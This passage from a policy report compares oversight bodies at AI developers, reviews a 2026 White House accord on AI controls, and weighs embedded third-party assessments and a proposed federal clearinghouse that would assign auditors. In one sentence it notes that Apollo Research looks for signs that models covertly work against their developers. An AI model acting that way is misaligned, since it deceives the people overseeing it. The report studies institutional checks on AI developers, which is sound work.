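Less is public about comparable bodies at the other large developers. According to Schuett and colleagues, DeepMind, now Google DeepMind, had an Institutional Review Committee in 2023 that oversaw its human rights policy and played a key part in the release of AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. They do not describe its members' terms or whether it could block a release. The Oversight Board's rulings on posts do not give it control over releases of Meta's AI models. This report has no information on the arrangements at xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, and identifies no outside body with power over its releases.

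The table also includes the earlier advisory councils. "Unknown" means the public descriptions considered here do not settle the point. The entries for Anthropic reflect its 2023 terms.

| Body | Appointment | Removal | Pay or equity | Information | Power | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's safety committee | Presumably the Foundation's board | Unknown | Pay unknown; the Foundation owns a large stake | The chair gets what the company's board gets | Can halt releases | Confidential proceedings |
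| Anthropic's trust | Existing trustees | Unknown; one-year terms | No stake allowed | Notice of some major actions | Elects and removes directors | Unknown |
| Meta's Oversight Board | Trustees | For breaches of its code | Paid from a trust that Meta funds | Meta can decline questions | Binding on individual posts | Publishes its rulings |
| DeepMind's review committee | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Oversaw human rights policy | Unknown |
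| DeepMind Health's panel | DeepMind | Unknown; one-year terms | Unpaid, later up to £6,157 a year | Wide, but not at the parent company | Advice | Free to publish |
| Google's 2019 council | Google | No protection | Unknown | No stated right to see cases | Advice | Google's summary |
| Axon's ethics board | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Saw products early | Advice, with a promise of consultation | Could speak publicly |
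| OpenAI's well-being council | OpenAI | Unknown | Unknown | Regular meetings | Advice | No stated right |

The bodies with the most power over AI models do not have the best publication rights. OpenAI's committee can stop a launch but keeps its reasons confidential. DeepMind Health's reviewers could publish almost anything but had no power to make decisions. Only Meta's board can both decide and publish, and it does so one post at a time. Companies may find it easier to grant one of these rights than both, because a body that blocked a model and publicly explained why could badly damage the company's reputation.

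The column on removal has the most gaps, although removal rules may matter most in a serious dispute. Companies announce new members but seldom publish the rules for dismissing them. They could disclose these rules without revealing trade secrets. If a company refused, outsiders would have a reason to assume that it can dismiss members at will.

### The White House accord

In September 2026 the leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Musk's SpaceXAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed a one-page accord at the White House. According to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*, they committed to "four layers of controls and audits", including internal evaluations, audits by an outside firm and reviews by each company's board of directors. The accord is voluntary, though President Trump called it "morally binding".

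Review by the board of directors has some value because directors can dismiss a chief executive. Directors who have read an auditor's warning also find it harder to plead ignorance in a later lawsuit, which gives them a personal reason to take the warning seriously. At a company whose directors rarely discussed safety, a regular review could change what managers prepare and record.

But directors are not independent outsiders. They usually owe their duties to the company and its shareholders, who may profit from an early launch, and the chief executive is often a director. At Meta, Mark Zuckerberg controls a majority of the shareholder votes and can replace directors who disagree with him. OpenAI is an exception, at least formally, because its directors must disregard shareholders' financial interests when they decide on safety. For OpenAI, the accord adds a review by much the same people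 who already control the committee.

The accord would be more useful if each board had to publish each year what it had reviewed, which recommendations from auditors it had rejected, and why. According to CBS News, the signatories promised to meet regularly and develop standards, so they could still agree on such a rule. Trump's new Super Intelligence Force could press them to do so, but its leaders report to Trump and his chief of staff, and Trump has relied on the companies to police themselves.

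### Letting someone else choose the auditor

The accord's outside audits raise an older problem because the company being checked usually chooses who checks it. In November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire to assess its models from inside the company. ITPro reported that OpenAI linked the work to its commitments under the accord. The assessors can talk to OpenAI's researchers and will see material that depends on their task, such as unreleased model versions, source code and training data.

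Apollo's terms are better than those of most advisory boards. A team of six will work inside OpenAI for four months and publish two reports. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential material, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how any removal affects its conclusions. Apollo cannot publish what it learns from conversations with staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, but it can report any refusal to confirm. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi quotes these terms and praises the choice of assessors, but argues that the access falls short of Altman's earlier pledge to give evaluators the same access as employees.

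OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* also lists protocols on disputes, conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods. These deal with pressure during an assessment, but OpenAI still picked the assessors and can choose whether to invite them back.

The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes that developers no longer choose their own auditors. A federal clearinghouse would accredit auditors against minimum standards, collect fees from developers that opted in, and assign an auditor to each audit. The Federation compares this with other industries, such as company accounting, where an independent board under government oversight accredits auditors. Its plan goes further, since US public companies still choose their own accounting firms.

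Assigning auditors at random could greatly change their incentives. Suppose an auditor earns $1 million a year from a developer and expects a critical report to cut its chance of another contract from 90% to 50%. The report would then cost it $400,000 on average. If the clearinghouse instead chose at random from five qualified auditors, each would have a one-in-five chance of the next assignment, whatever it had written about the last one.

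A lottery needs more than one auditor qualified for each job, however, and OpenAI's four assessors do different work. For example, Apollo is looking for signs that models covertly work against their developers, while Goodfire studies what happens inside a model during training. If only one group can do a particular job, the clearinghouse would have to pay for new auditors to learn it before it could assign them at random, which is one reason the Federation wants stable funding for newcomers.

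Because the fees are optional, the developers most in need of an audit could stay out. Customers would be able to see who was absent and might treat it as a bad sign, but this would put pressure on developers only if customers cared enough to buy elsewhere. Congress could instead make participation compulsory for the largest models, though companies would then fight harder over the rules.

A more serious problem is that a federal clearinghouse would depend on the federal government. The Federation cites *Trump v. Slaughter* as a reason to rely on private auditors, but the same ruling would make it hard to protect the clearinghouse's head from dismissal. A president who wanted gentler audits could appoint a head willing to withdraw accreditation from strict auditors or steer assignments to lenient ones. The plan would move some of the power over auditors from the developer to the White House.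 Assigning auditors by public lottery and letting them appeal the loss of accreditation in court would limit that power.

OpenAI could adopt part of the idea without waiting for Congress. Its Safety and Security Committee, instead of its managers, could choose the assessors, agree their fees and receive their reports first. DeepMind's health panel did something similar when it hired its own security company. The Foundation can already require the company to supply reasonable resources for its mission under the memorandum, so the committee could ask for the money now. The assessors would still depend on OpenAI for their income, but the managers whose work they had criticised would no longer decide whether to rehire them.
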